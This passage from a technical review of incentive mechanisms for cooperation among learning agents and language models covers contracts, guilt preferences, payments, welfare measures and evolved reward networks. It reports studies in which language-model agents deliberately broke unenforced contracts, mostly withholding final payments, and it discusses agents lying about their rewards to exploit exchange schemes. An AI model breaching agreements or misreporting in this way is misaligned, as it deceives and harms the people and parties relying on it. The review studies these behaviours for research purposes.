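An agent's owner must agree to give it an engineered preference such as guilt, and outsiders can't easily check whether the agent has that preference. In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, the owner has some reason to agree. With a guilt weight of 1, no envy and a starting cooperation probability of 0.5, two agents with guilt reach mutual cooperation and get −1 each. If one owner leaves guilt out, that owner's agent drifts toward defection. Once it cooperates less than a third of the time, the agent with guilt starts to defect too, and both end up with −2.

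This protection lasts only while the guilty agent keeps learning. If its owner freezes the policy after training, the other owner can retrain their own agent without guilt and get 0 per round. In Cleanup, where guilty agents are exploitable, an owner may not have to wait for the other's policy to be frozen.

For payments, the consent in question is the recipient's. LIO assumes that recipients cannot reject an incentive, but they can have reason to, even though the payments are never negative. The ordinary learner that cooperated for payments while its LIO partner defected got an extrinsic reward of about −3, a point less than under mutual defection. If the payment is 1.1 and the learner's owner can spend it, the owner comes out slightly ahead, at −1.9. If the payment is only a number added during training, the owner has lost a point and should have blocked it. Yang and colleagues leave open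 how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others, but they suggest looking at research on reward tampering, which studies how agents can interfere with the source of their own rewards.

A recipient can also exploit the payments by cooperating less often so that the payer offers more. In the earlier example, agent 1 gains 0.2 points per round after the next update if it raises its payment for agent 2's cooperation by one point. Suppose the weight on the cost of payments is 0.3. If agent 2 always cooperates, the extra point costs 0.3, so agent 1 lowers the payment. If agent 2 cooperates only half the time, the extra point costs 0.15, so agent 1 keeps raising the payment until it reaches the cap of 3. Agent 2 then makes a net 2 points each time it cooperates. The meta-gradient does not account for this strategy because it is calculated as if agent 2 were an ordinary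 learner, which would cooperate more when paid more.

Any scheme that uses other agents' rewards is vulnerable to false reports. The guilty agent that always cooperated because of a change of units would also do so if agent 2's owner multiplied its reported losses by ten. Rescaling each agent's rewards to their own range, as in *Fairness over Equality*, would cancel that lie, but not lies about only some rewards. Under reward exchange, an agent that hides a point keeps the share it should have passed on. At the threshold estimated for Commons Harvest, where agents keep 29% of their reward, an agent gains an extra 0.71 for each apple it hides.

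DRIVE is similarly vulnerable. If two agents both cooperate but agent 2 reports an average of −2 instead of −1, the exchange moves a point from agent 1 to agent 2, so agent 1 gets −2 and agent 2 gets 0. The designers' experiments with these schemes mostly assume honest messages, though Phan and colleagues tested agents that ignored parts of the MATE protocol.

### Contracts that anyone can veto

Formal contracts make consent part of the game. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proposed them for reinforcement learners in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), also known as "Get It in Writing". A contract is a rule that sets how much reward passes between the agents in each situation. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If none does, the transfers are binding for the rest of the game. After a veto, the agents play the original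 game.

Suppose a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes any agent that defects pay the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by half a point whatever the other agent does. Both agents expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it, so both have a reason to sign.

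The central theorem is that, with contracts, behaviour in every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. In such an equilibrium, every agent's choice is the best one at each point in the game, including points that play never reaches. For two agents, the result follows by reasoning backwards from the veto. Agent 2 knows that a veto leads to −2, so it accepts any contract that promises at least that much. Agent 1 gets the rest of the total, so it proposes the contract with the largest total.

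By the same reasoning, the proposer can take all of the gain. Agent 1 can add a fixed transfer of 1 point from agent 2 to itself, whatever happens. Both still cooperate, but agent 1 now gets 0 and agent 2 gets −2, the same as it would have had without a contract. Agent 2 consented and the total is as high as it can be, yet agent 1 gets as much as if it had defected while agent 2 cooperated.

The theorem has three conditions. The agents must observe the full state of the game, since a transfer can't depend on something nobody saw. One agent must make the proposal. And the available contracts must be varied enough to include one that makes the best behaviour worthwhile for everyone. If the only contracts available were fines of up to half a point, the agents would still defect on each other.

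The condition about who proposes the contract matters. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, analyse a version in which every agent proposes a contract and the group votes. Cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is everyone rejecting every contract and defecting, because a single agent's acceptance changes nothing if the others refuse. They also cite a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that side payments do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player commits to them alone, so the agreement has to be mutual.

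Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents, in five runs each. A person wrote the family of contracts for each game, which takes some of the same knowledge as engineering a payment. Two short papers work on these weaknesses. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) searches for good contracts automatically and treats feasibility as one of the objectives. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) reports that a principal with a fairness goal learned a single linear contract that equalised the agents' outcomes without lowering overall performance.

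The largest assumption is that contracts are enforced. In these experiments the simulator transfers the reward, and no agent can break a contract it has signed. Two companies using such contracts would need an escrow service, a court or some other third party that can see what the agents did and enforce payment.

### When the agents are language models

A deployed language model usually keeps its parameters fixed. It may behave differently later in a conversation, but only because its context contains more text. Payments don't change the recipient's parameters, so the first factor in the chain rule for LIO's meta-gradient is zero, which makes the meta-gradient zero too.

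The problem is easier in another respect, because a language model can read an offer before it acts, as the taxpayers in *The AI Economist* could. A good offer may therefore work immediately. For this reason, recent experiments state the incentives in words and let the models negotiate. None of the experiments described below trains an incentive function.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma from the running example, with 3 points added to every payoff. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. In the contract condition, every model proposed a set of transfers, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winning one before choosing its action. Other conditions used repeated play, a record of each partner's past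 behaviour, or a mediator that the models could let choose for them.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The second column shows the result of a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replace the others.

| | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partner's record | 0.32 | – |
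| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best in the mixed population, and a single well-designed proposal was often enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. The researchers repeated each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single combination. They tested contracts only in single-shot games where no model could withhold transfers.

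Signing a contract did not guarantee a model a good deal. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer game and compares ways of writing the contract down. Two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each move costs a chip of the square's colour, and each player starts with chips of mainly one colour. Players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforces these promises. Across six models, players broke 32% of the promises when payment came due, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

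In one version, a separate judge model turned the negotiated agreement into code that moved the chips automatically. A player that could not pay what it owed scored zero for the game. Joint reward rose from 77% of the maximum without contracts to 89%. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at every turn to decide whether a move was covered. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, the share of games in which both reached the goal was:

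- 61% without a contract
- 79% with a coded contract
- 46% with a contract in ordinary language

Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips from the other, so the players had to make further deals. With ordinary-language contracts, they proposed fewer than half as many deals as under the other kind, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract as a reason they didn't need it.

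On boards where only one player depended on the other, coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and didn't significantly change the stronger player's. This is nearly the reverse of the theorem's result, in which the proposer takes everything. The stronger player could have refused or asked for more, but about half of these contracts gave both players the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues ran most models once per board and never paired different models, so it's unclear whether a tougher partner would have been as generous.

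Agents can also do the enforcing themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a public goods game. Every round, each model joins either a group whose members can reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each member has an incentive to leave it to the others. This makes enforcement a second social dilemma. The paper's main finding is that reasoning models tend to free-ride.

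*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that nobody enforces. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. They can't talk after signing. The study used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and told each model to maximise its own utility.

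The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts did not benefit both sides. These contracts came from the environments where prices, spoilage and losses were most random. A veto protects an agent only if the agent can tell what a contract is worth, which these models often couldn't do.

To study breaches separately, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that complied until the model breached. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when playing the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. It earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a programmed customer that complied. Making contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed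 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 3% and 13%. It also cut their earnings, and suppliers given both instructions earned well below the programmed supplier. Because the instructions lower earnings, an owner has much the same reason to leave them out of the prompt as to avoid installing guilt.

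## Does more cooperation mean more welfare?

More cooperation usually means more welfare, but not always. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every switch from defecting to cooperating adds 1 point to the two agents' total reward, but one agent can gain more than that point, leaving the other worse off. In other games, an incentive can use up more reward than the resulting cooperation adds.

### Incentives that serve the giver

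In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO agent rewards an ordinary learner for cooperating but defects itself. Yang and colleagues report a joint reward close to −3 per round for this pair, better than the −4 of mutual defection but worse than the −2 of mutual cooperation. Compared with mutual defection, the LIO agent gained about 2 points and the learner lost about 1, not counting the incentive rewards. Yang and colleagues warn that agents could use incentives to exploit others in this way.

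The LIO agent defects because an ordinary learner gives it no reward to offset the point it would lose by cooperating. Two LIO agents reach −2 only because each rewards the other.

Free payments can even make the group worse off. Suppose cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 2.5 points instead of 1 and still raised the other agent's by 2. Mutual cooperation would then yield −2.5 each, less than the −2 of mutual defection. But each LIO agent would still gain 2 points from the other's cooperation, and the maximum payment of 3 would more than offset the other's 2.5-point loss. With exact gradients and free payments, both agents would learn to cooperate and end up worse off than if neither could pay.

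A giver that bore the full cost would not make a payment of more than 2.5 points to get a benefit of 2. Charging givers for their payments therefore protects the group as well as the giver, at least when no third party is affected. But charging the full amount can also stop payments that are worth making.

### Do payments count as a loss?

LIO and MetaGrad account for incentive payments differently. LIO applies a weighted penalty to the giver but leaves payments out of the group's score, which is correct if the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains. MetaGrad's planner subtracts its payments from the sum of extrinsic rewards without adding back what recipients receive, as if the payments used up resources.

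The choice can reverse a comparison. The table shows the total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma when a planner pays each agent 1.5 for cooperating or threatens to fine each agent 1.5 for defecting.

| | No incentives, both defect | Payments, both cooperate | Threat of fines, both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments cancel out | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Payments are lost | −4 | −5 | −2 |

If payments are lost, paying for cooperation is worse than leaving the agents to defect. A smaller payment doesn't help, because it has to exceed 1 point per agent, and each agent's cooperation adds only 1 point to the total. Fines avoid the problem as long as nobody defects. (In Harvest, where agents did keep fining each other, the fines used up much of the gain.)

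In the Escape Room games that MetaGrad solved, the best total was well above zero both before and after payments. But with seven agents and six required lever-pullers, the best total would be 4 before payments and about −2 after them, while the total would be 0 if everyone stood still.

Neither accounting method is right for every case. A payment between two companies cancels out in their joint total, but the electricity or computing time a planner uses for incentives is lost.

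### How the measure steers a planner

The measure of welfare also affects which incentives a planner learns. Adding 3 points to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes them all non-negative. The agents then get 3 and 0 when one exploits the other, and 1 each when both defect. The total is higher for exploitation (3) than for mutual defection (2). Multiplying the total by an equality score, which here is 0 for exploitation and 1 for mutual defection, reverses the order, giving 0 and 2 respectively.

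The welfare measure in MetaGrad's taxed economy, productivity times equality, is a product of this kind, so a planner can raise welfare by raising either factor. Redistributing income raises equality at once, but productivity responds more slowly because agents need many policy updates to change how much they work.

This probably explains the MetaGrad run described earlier, in which welfare peaked early and productivity then collapsed before recovering. When welfare peaked, incomes were nearly equal, but agents had not yet adjusted how much they worked.

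If a tax raises equality from 0.5 to 0.9, welfare improves even when productivity falls by up to 44%, and at first productivity hardly falls. A planner that maximised total coins would not have had this reason to equalise incomes, because redistribution moves coins without creating any. The early peak was therefore partly due to the chosen measure, and anyone who had stopped training there would have reported a success. By the end of training, MetaGrad's advantage came from higher productivity.

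### Is the cheapest incentive the best one?

Research on institutional incentives usually looks for the cheapest way to reach a given level of cooperation. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, ask which incentive maximises welfare instead. Their players imitate each other and do not use reinforcement learning. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with that of another and copies the other's strategy with probability

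1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

where β is the strength of selection. With a high β, players nearly always copy whoever earns more.

In the simplest version, cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. With b = 2 and c = 1, this is the running Prisoner's Dilemma with 2 points added to every payoff. An institution spends θ on each cooperator, whose payoff rises by aθ, where a is the efficiency of the reward. Welfare is everyone's payoff, including rewards, minus the institution's spending. With i cooperators, it comes to

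i × (b − c + (a − 1)θ)

At an efficiency of 1, the reward is a pure transfer and cancels out of total welfare. At 0.8, a fifth of the spending is lost. Above 1, each point spent creates more than a point of payoff, so welfare can keep rising as the institution spends more, even after everyone cooperates.

The main theorem for rewards states that the best incentive is either zero or close to the amount that exactly cancels the advantage of defecting. In a population of N players, this amount is (c + b/(N − 1))/a. It comes to about 1.28 in one of the paper's numerical cases, which has 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and an efficiency of 0.8. For very strong selection, the paper's formulas give these values:

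| Reward per cooperator | Long-run share of cooperation | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25,937 |
| 1.28 (exact cancellation) | 50% | 38,569 |
| Slightly more | 100% | 23,009 |

An incentive that produces full cooperation does worse on this score than no incentive at all. But the score is a questionable measure of welfare, because it adds up welfare only over the steps in which the population still contains both strategies. When neither strategy has an advantage, the population stays mixed for longer, which raises the score. The score leaves out the long period of full cooperation that may follow the mixed period.

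In the long-run average, by contrast, the goals of cooperation and welfare barely differ. With a reward of 1.28, a population of 100 cooperators produces about 74 points per round after the institution's spending, while a population of defectors produces none. If selection has a strength of 1 and new strategies appear rarely, the paper's formula for the share of cooperation implies that average welfare is highest at a reward of about 1.35, when 99.7% of players cooperate. A higher reward would slightly increase cooperation but slightly reduce welfare, because the institution would pay every cooperator more to convert the last few defectors.

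The same problem affects the comparison of rewards with punishments. Punishment reduces welfare twice in this model, because the institution spends θ and the defector loses an additional amount. Nguyen and colleagues find that the best punishment is often zero unless cooperation brings very large benefits. In their example of a useful punishment, the benefits are 25 times the cost. When there are 100 players and reward and punishment are equally efficient, reward beats a punishment of the same strength if the efficiency is at least about 0.09.

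Yet punishment takes away no points once everyone cooperates, and the score leaves out that situation. In the numerical case above, 100 cooperators would produce 100 points per round under a threat of punishment, compared with 74 under rewards. The finding that rewards are better holds during the transition to cooperation, but punishment could be better if cooperation lasts.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, found a clearer gap between cost and welfare. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each played a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, then copied the most successful one. In each pairing, two cooperators got 1 each, a lone defector got 1.8, and everyone else got nothing. The institution supported only cooperators with few cooperating neighbours.

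When the support threshold was three cooperating neighbours, the cheapest incentive that produced more than 90% cooperation was about 2.6 per supported cooperator. Welfare was highest at an incentive of 3.0, which cost the institution more in total. Nguyen and colleagues plotted welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, so the graph does not show how many points the extra spending gained.

This result is about cost and welfare, not cooperation and welfare. The simulations used a default efficiency of 1, so spending cancelled out and only the game's payoffs affected welfare. In this game, any player that switches to cooperating raises the total payoff, whatever its neighbours do. More cooperation therefore meant more welfare, and an institution that minimised its budget stopped too early.

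### When nobody may end up worse off

The total can rise even when one learner ends up worse off, as the learner that ended up at −3 did. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) study incentives that must leave every agent at least as well off as before, a condition called individual rationality.

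In their model, each agent controls one number, such as a price, and keeps adjusting it in the direction that raises its own payoff, much as a policy gradient learner does. A regulator taxes some agents and pays others, and the transfers always sum to zero. The transfers have three parts:

- a linear part, which changes the agents' slopes and so moves the equilibrium;
- a quadratic part, which can keep the agents from drifting away from it;
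- a lump sum, which compensates agents that would otherwise lose.

Because transfers cancel out, the regulator can compensate everyone only if the agents' total payoff is at least as high as before. If it is, the regulator can give each agent its old payoff plus a share of any surplus.

The same arithmetic applies to LIO and the ordinary learner. Their total of −3 is 1 point higher than under mutual defection, so a real transfer of 1 to 2 points from the LIO agent would leave both at least as well off as if they had both defected. A transfer of 1.5 would give each −1.5.

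Yan and colleagues also require the result to be an equilibrium and Pareto efficient, meaning no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. With three or more agents, and under the paper's assumptions about the payoffs, this does not restrict the regulator. It can still reach the outcome it ranks highest among those that do not lower the total, because it can set the transfers so that any change that helps one agent hurts another.

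With two agents, there is no third party to use in this way. At an equilibrium, a small change by agent 1 has almost no effect on its own final payoff, so any effect on the total comes from agent 2's payoff, and vice versa. If both agents could still raise the total by small changes, each could help the other with almost no loss to itself, and both would gain if both did so. The outcome is therefore Pareto efficient only if at least one agent can no longer raise the total by a small change.

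The guarantee covers only the final state, so an agent may lose on the way there. The regulator also has to know every agent's payoff function, though not how fast the agents adjust.

### Why priority can backfire

A regulator may want to favour one agent, for example a poorer one, by giving its payoff more weight in the welfare measure. Yan and colleagues show that this can leave no agent better off, not even the favoured one. They call this result the "agent priority paradox".

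Their two-agent example has the payoffs

f₁ = −(x₁ − 4)² − x₂² + 2x₁x₂ and f₂ = −(x₂ − 4)² − 2x₁x₂

Without a regulator, the agents settle at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, where agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets −16. The table shows what happens as the regulator gives agent 2 more weight, assuming the agents split any surplus equally. The two weights add up to 1.

| Agent 2's weight | Total payoff | Agent 2 before transfers | Agent 2 after transfers |
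|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −8 | −20 | −12 |
| 0.60 | −9 | −16 | −12.5 |
| 0.67 | −12 | −12 | −14 |
| 0.72 | −16 | −8.7 | −16 |

Increasing the weight moves the agents toward outcomes that are better for agent 2 before transfers but worse for the two combined. At a weight of 0.72, no surplus remains. Agent 2 has to transfer its entire gain to compensate agent 1, so neither ends up better off than when they started.

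The paradox arises only because the regulator applies the weights to payoffs before transfers. If it weighted payoffs after transfers, it would choose the outcome with the highest total, −8, and give agent 2 the whole surplus. Agent 2 would then get −8 and agent 1 would still get 0. A designer who wants to help a particular agent does better to maximise the total and favour that agent when dividing it.

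In another example, four firms set prices for competing products, and the regulator gives two of them most of the weight. The regulator's preferred outcome would lower the firms' total profit from 4.16 to −0.23, so no set of transfers could compensate all of them. The best attainable outcome leaves every firm with exactly its old profit, although the weighted measure of welfare goes up.

All four prices also rise, one of them from 3.26 to 4.23. Yan and colleagues present this as a possible tool for controlling prices without harming companies. But customers are not agents in the model, so the welfare measure and the guarantee that nobody ends up worse off both leave out their losses. In the paper's pollution example, the regulator includes harm to outsiders by subtracting a penalty for total production. The firms then produce less, and each keeps its old profit.

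## Can a designed rule have learned parameters?

Yes, a person can write the form of an incentive and let training set the numbers in it. MetaGrad's taxes partly worked this way, because the planner learned the tax rates but not the income brackets.

A rule with few parameters needs less data than a large network. People can read it, and it is sometimes simple enough for a proof. But training can only choose among the outcomes that the rule's form allows. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma from *Fairness over Equality*, agent 2 gets 5 points less in every cell. If training sets one guilt weight and one envy weight for both agents, a guilt weight above 1/3 makes agent 1 cooperate, but agent 2 defects whatever the envy weight because it is always behind. The best total these two weights can produce is −8, although mutual cooperation gives −7.

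A slightly wider form that let the envy weight fall below −1/3 would recover the missing point. Being behind would then count as a reward, and agent 2 would cooperate too. A designer who thinks of envy as a penalty would probably rule out negative weights in advance.

### Preferences that evolve

Hughes and colleagues found their envy and guilt weights by testing many values. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, replaced this search with simulated evolution, and allowed the weights to take either sign. Each agent trains on its extrinsic reward plus

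u = v₁ · max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂·f + b₂, 0)

where f lists the fading reward totals of all five agents in the game, the agent's own first. The lists w₁ and w₂ hold five weights each, so the whole "reward network" has 14 numbers. It can make other agents' success pleasant or unpleasant, but it can't reward cleaning as such, because its only inputs are rewards.

Policies learn by reinforcement within an agent's lifetime, while the 14 numbers change only through selection, which copies successful networks with small random changes. A burn-in of 4 million steps before copying gives policies time to learn under these networks.

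Selection can favour selfish networks. Suppose that some networks make agents always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, others make them always defect, and a share q of the population cooperates. With random pairing, a cooperator expects −3 + 2q and a defector −2 + 2q. The defector expects 1 point more for every q, so selection based on each agent's own reward eliminates the cooperators.

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was assortative matchmaking, which ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and puts those of similar rank in the same game. With perfect sorting, cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma would get −1 each and defectors −2, so selection would favour cooperation. The researchers measured an agent's cooperativeness in Cleanup by the number of steps it spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far its reward fell below the group's average.

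The other remedy keeps the matching random but gives all five players in a game the same reward network, whose fitness is the group's total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative network would then score −2 and a selfish one −4, and no player could gain by having a more selfish network than its partner. Policies still compete on individual reward. They evolve in a separate population from the reward networks, so a reward network has to work with many different policies.

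With a population of 50 agents, the results were:

| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared within each game | As high as inequity aversion | As high as inequity aversion |

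Sorting alone achieved nothing, presumably because it gives an agent no reason to cooperate while it is learning. A second version of the shared network used each agent's expected future rewards instead of past ones. This version did worse and was less stable, probably because the reward network helps little until the agents have learned to estimate those rewards well.

The evolved numbers differed between games. In Cleanup, one of the two outer weights (v₁ and v₂) was close to zero, and the researchers suggest that finding other agents' rewards rewarding was enough. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to discourage overharvesting.

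Evolution therefore matched the hand-designed rule without anyone choosing the weights, but did not beat it. It also needs a single operator who can install the same network in every player and select networks by the group's total. An owner who removed the network from one agent would again have the defector's 1-point advantage.

### Tokens that adjust to the rewards

MATE has only one incentive parameter, the size of its token. *MEDIATE* reports tests of sizes from 0 to 8 in the game Coins. A token of 1 worked well with two agents, but failed when the researchers divided all the game's rewards by ten. With more agents, the range of good sizes narrowed. Pairs of agents with matching tokens, either 1 and 1 or 2 and 2, also cooperated more than a pair with 1 and 2.

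*MEDIATE* therefore starts every token at 0.1 and changes it after each epoch according to

new token = max(token + 0.1 · (V_new − V_old)/V_old · |r_min|, 0)

Here V_old and V_new are the agent's typical value estimates in the previous and current epochs, and r_min is the lowest reward it has received so far. Suppose r_min is −3 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an agent's estimate falls from −20 to −24. Its token grows by 0.1 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.06. If the estimate later rises back to −20, the token shrinks by 0.05.

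*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) restates the rule with the absolute difference between the estimates, which drops the sign of the change. When the estimates are negative, this version could only lower the token, but in the original description the token rises as a negative estimate falls further.

The agents then average their tokens without revealing them. Each agent splits its token into random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends the rest to the other agents. Each then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum, and the average is calculated from the announced sums. With only two agents this hides nothing, because each can work out the other's token from the average and its own. In the "synchronised" variant, agents replace their own tokens with the average before the next update. In the "isolated" variant,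 they use the average for exchanges but keep updating their own tokens.

The researchers ran each method with eight random seeds. The table gives total reward for Harvest and, for Coins, the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour.

| | Coins, 2 agents, rewards ÷ 10 | Coins, 6 agents | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1,192 |
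| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| Learned tokens, no averaging | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
| Learned tokens, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1,232 |
| Learned tokens, synchronised | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1,212 |

An agent that ignored colour would score about 0.50 with two agents and 0.17 with six. Learned tokens clearly helped when rewards were small. Averaging seems essential with six agents, but both averaged versions varied a lot there (±0.16), so their lead over MATE is uncertain. The Harvest column is weak evidence about cooperation, because ordinary learners did about as well as the others.

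The update adapts to the scale of the rewards, which a fixed token can't do. But it doesn't account for the gain from defecting, which determines how large the token has to be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins with two and four agents, the learned tokens settled above 1, which happened to be large enough. DRIVE avoids this problem because it doesn't use tokens.

### Rewards inferred from ranked runs

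Both of these methods adjust an incentive while agents are using it. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) instead fits a reward function to recorded behaviour before training the agents that will use it. The goal is cooperative resilience, which means a group's ability to withstand disruptions.

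Their main environment was a small version of Harvest with two agents, an 8 by 8 grid and one tree with 16 apples. The method has four steps:

1. Agents acting at random play 500 episodes of 1,000 steps. Halfway through each episode, a disruption removes some of the apples.
2. A formula scores each episode for resilience.
3. An optimiser looks for a reward function that gives higher-scoring episodes a larger total reward than lower-scoring ones.
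4. New agents train on that reward function, either alone or added to their reward for eating apples.

The score uses four indicators: apples eaten, apples left, inequality, and how long agents go without food. For each, it compares the disrupted run with an undisturbed one. Suppose an indicator stays normal for 500 steps, averages 60% of its normal level during 100 steps of decline, and averages 90% during 400 steps of recovery. Its score is (500 + 60 + 360)/1,000 = 0.92. The published formula has integrals where it should use averages, which would count the durations twice. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the indicators' scores, so one bad result counts heavily. Three scores of 0.92 and one of 0.30 give 0.61, compared with an ordinary average of 0.77.

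Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared three forms of reward function: a weighted sum of six hand-written features, a weighted sum of the raw grid contents, and a neural network. The features were the number of apples left, each agent's distance to the nearest apple, the difference between those distances, and the density of apples around each agent. The six-feature version did best when combined with the reward for eating. The neural network could in principle have represented more, but the researchers think 500 episodes were too few to train it.

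They tested the winning version in 500 episodes of 5,000 steps with three new disruptions: a loss of apples, a period of slower regrowth, and 150 steps in which one agent moved at random. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, much less often than the baselines did, and ate more apples in total. They were significantly more resilient than agents trained with PPO on apples alone, but not significantly more resilient than agents trained with QMIX, a method that trains a team on a joint value estimate.

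The researchers then repeated the procedure with four agents, three trees and a 16 by 16 grid, and tested each method in 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps:

| | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward plus own apples | 0.889 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| PPO, own apples only | 0.814 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
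| Random actions | 0.274 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The method's improvements over PPO in apples eaten and episode length were statistically significant, but its improvement in resilience, which it is meant to raise, was not.

It's hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the learned weights. The researchers picked the winner from 27 combinations of forms and fitting methods, using several performance measures, but did no comparable search for the baselines. They did not compare the winner with the same six features under hand-set weights, or with inequity aversion. Some rejected versions had high resilience only because their agents left most apples uneaten, so a designer who ranks episodes still has to choose the score carefully. Computing the score requires seeing the whole environment and knowing when the disruption started.

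In this method, people wrote the form of the rule and training set its weights. A language model can also write the form. In Wyse and colleagues' experiment, a judge model did this by turning negotiated contracts into code, which a person can read and check before it runs. Each contract covered a single game, so the experiment tested how well models write a rule but not whether they can improve one after seeing its effects.

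### Estimating what agents want while steering them

Yan and colleagues' regulator had to know every agent's payoff function to set transfers. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lets the planner start without that knowledge. Each agent i chooses a number xᵢ from a fixed range. Its total cost is a private cost ℓᵢ(xᵢ) plus pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ is a price set by the planner (a subsidy if negative). The planner knows which action it wants from each agent and assumes that ℓᵢ is a polynomial, but it doesn't know the coefficients, which make up the agent's "type".

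An agent that minimises its total cost picks the point where ℓᵢ′(xᵢ) + pᵢ = 0. Every observed response therefore gives the planner one linear equation in the unknown coefficients. One of the simulated agents in the paper has the cost x + 0.5x², with x between −1 and 1. If the planner knows only that the cost has the form ax + bx², and sees x = 0.2 at a price of −1.2 and x = −0.2 at a price of −0.8, it can write

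- a + 0.4b = 1.2
- a − 0.4b = 0.8

so a = 1 and b = 0.5. To get the action 0.5, it should set a price of −1.5. In the paper, the recorded prices contain noise, so the planner combines many observations by least squares. It discards responses at either end of the range, because an agent at a limit would do the same at many different prices.

The planner alternates between probing, when it sets random prices and updates its estimates, and steering, when it sets the price that would be right if the estimates were correct. It returns to probing whenever its accumulated information falls below a threshold that grows like t^γ · log t, where t is the number of rounds and γ is at least 2/3 but below 1. The planner therefore never stops probing permanently, but it probes in a shrinking share of the rounds.

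Regret is the squared distance between what the agents did and the planner's target, summed over all rounds. The main theorem states that regret grows no faster than t^γ · log t, so average regret goes to zero. The bound is lowest at γ = 2/3, the smallest value the theorem allows, and even there the bound on average regret falls only fivefold between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. Nearly all of the bound comes from probing, because the regret from steering grows only like t^(1−γ). The two would roughly balance at γ = 1/2, so the printed proof gives no reason why γ has to be at least 2/3.

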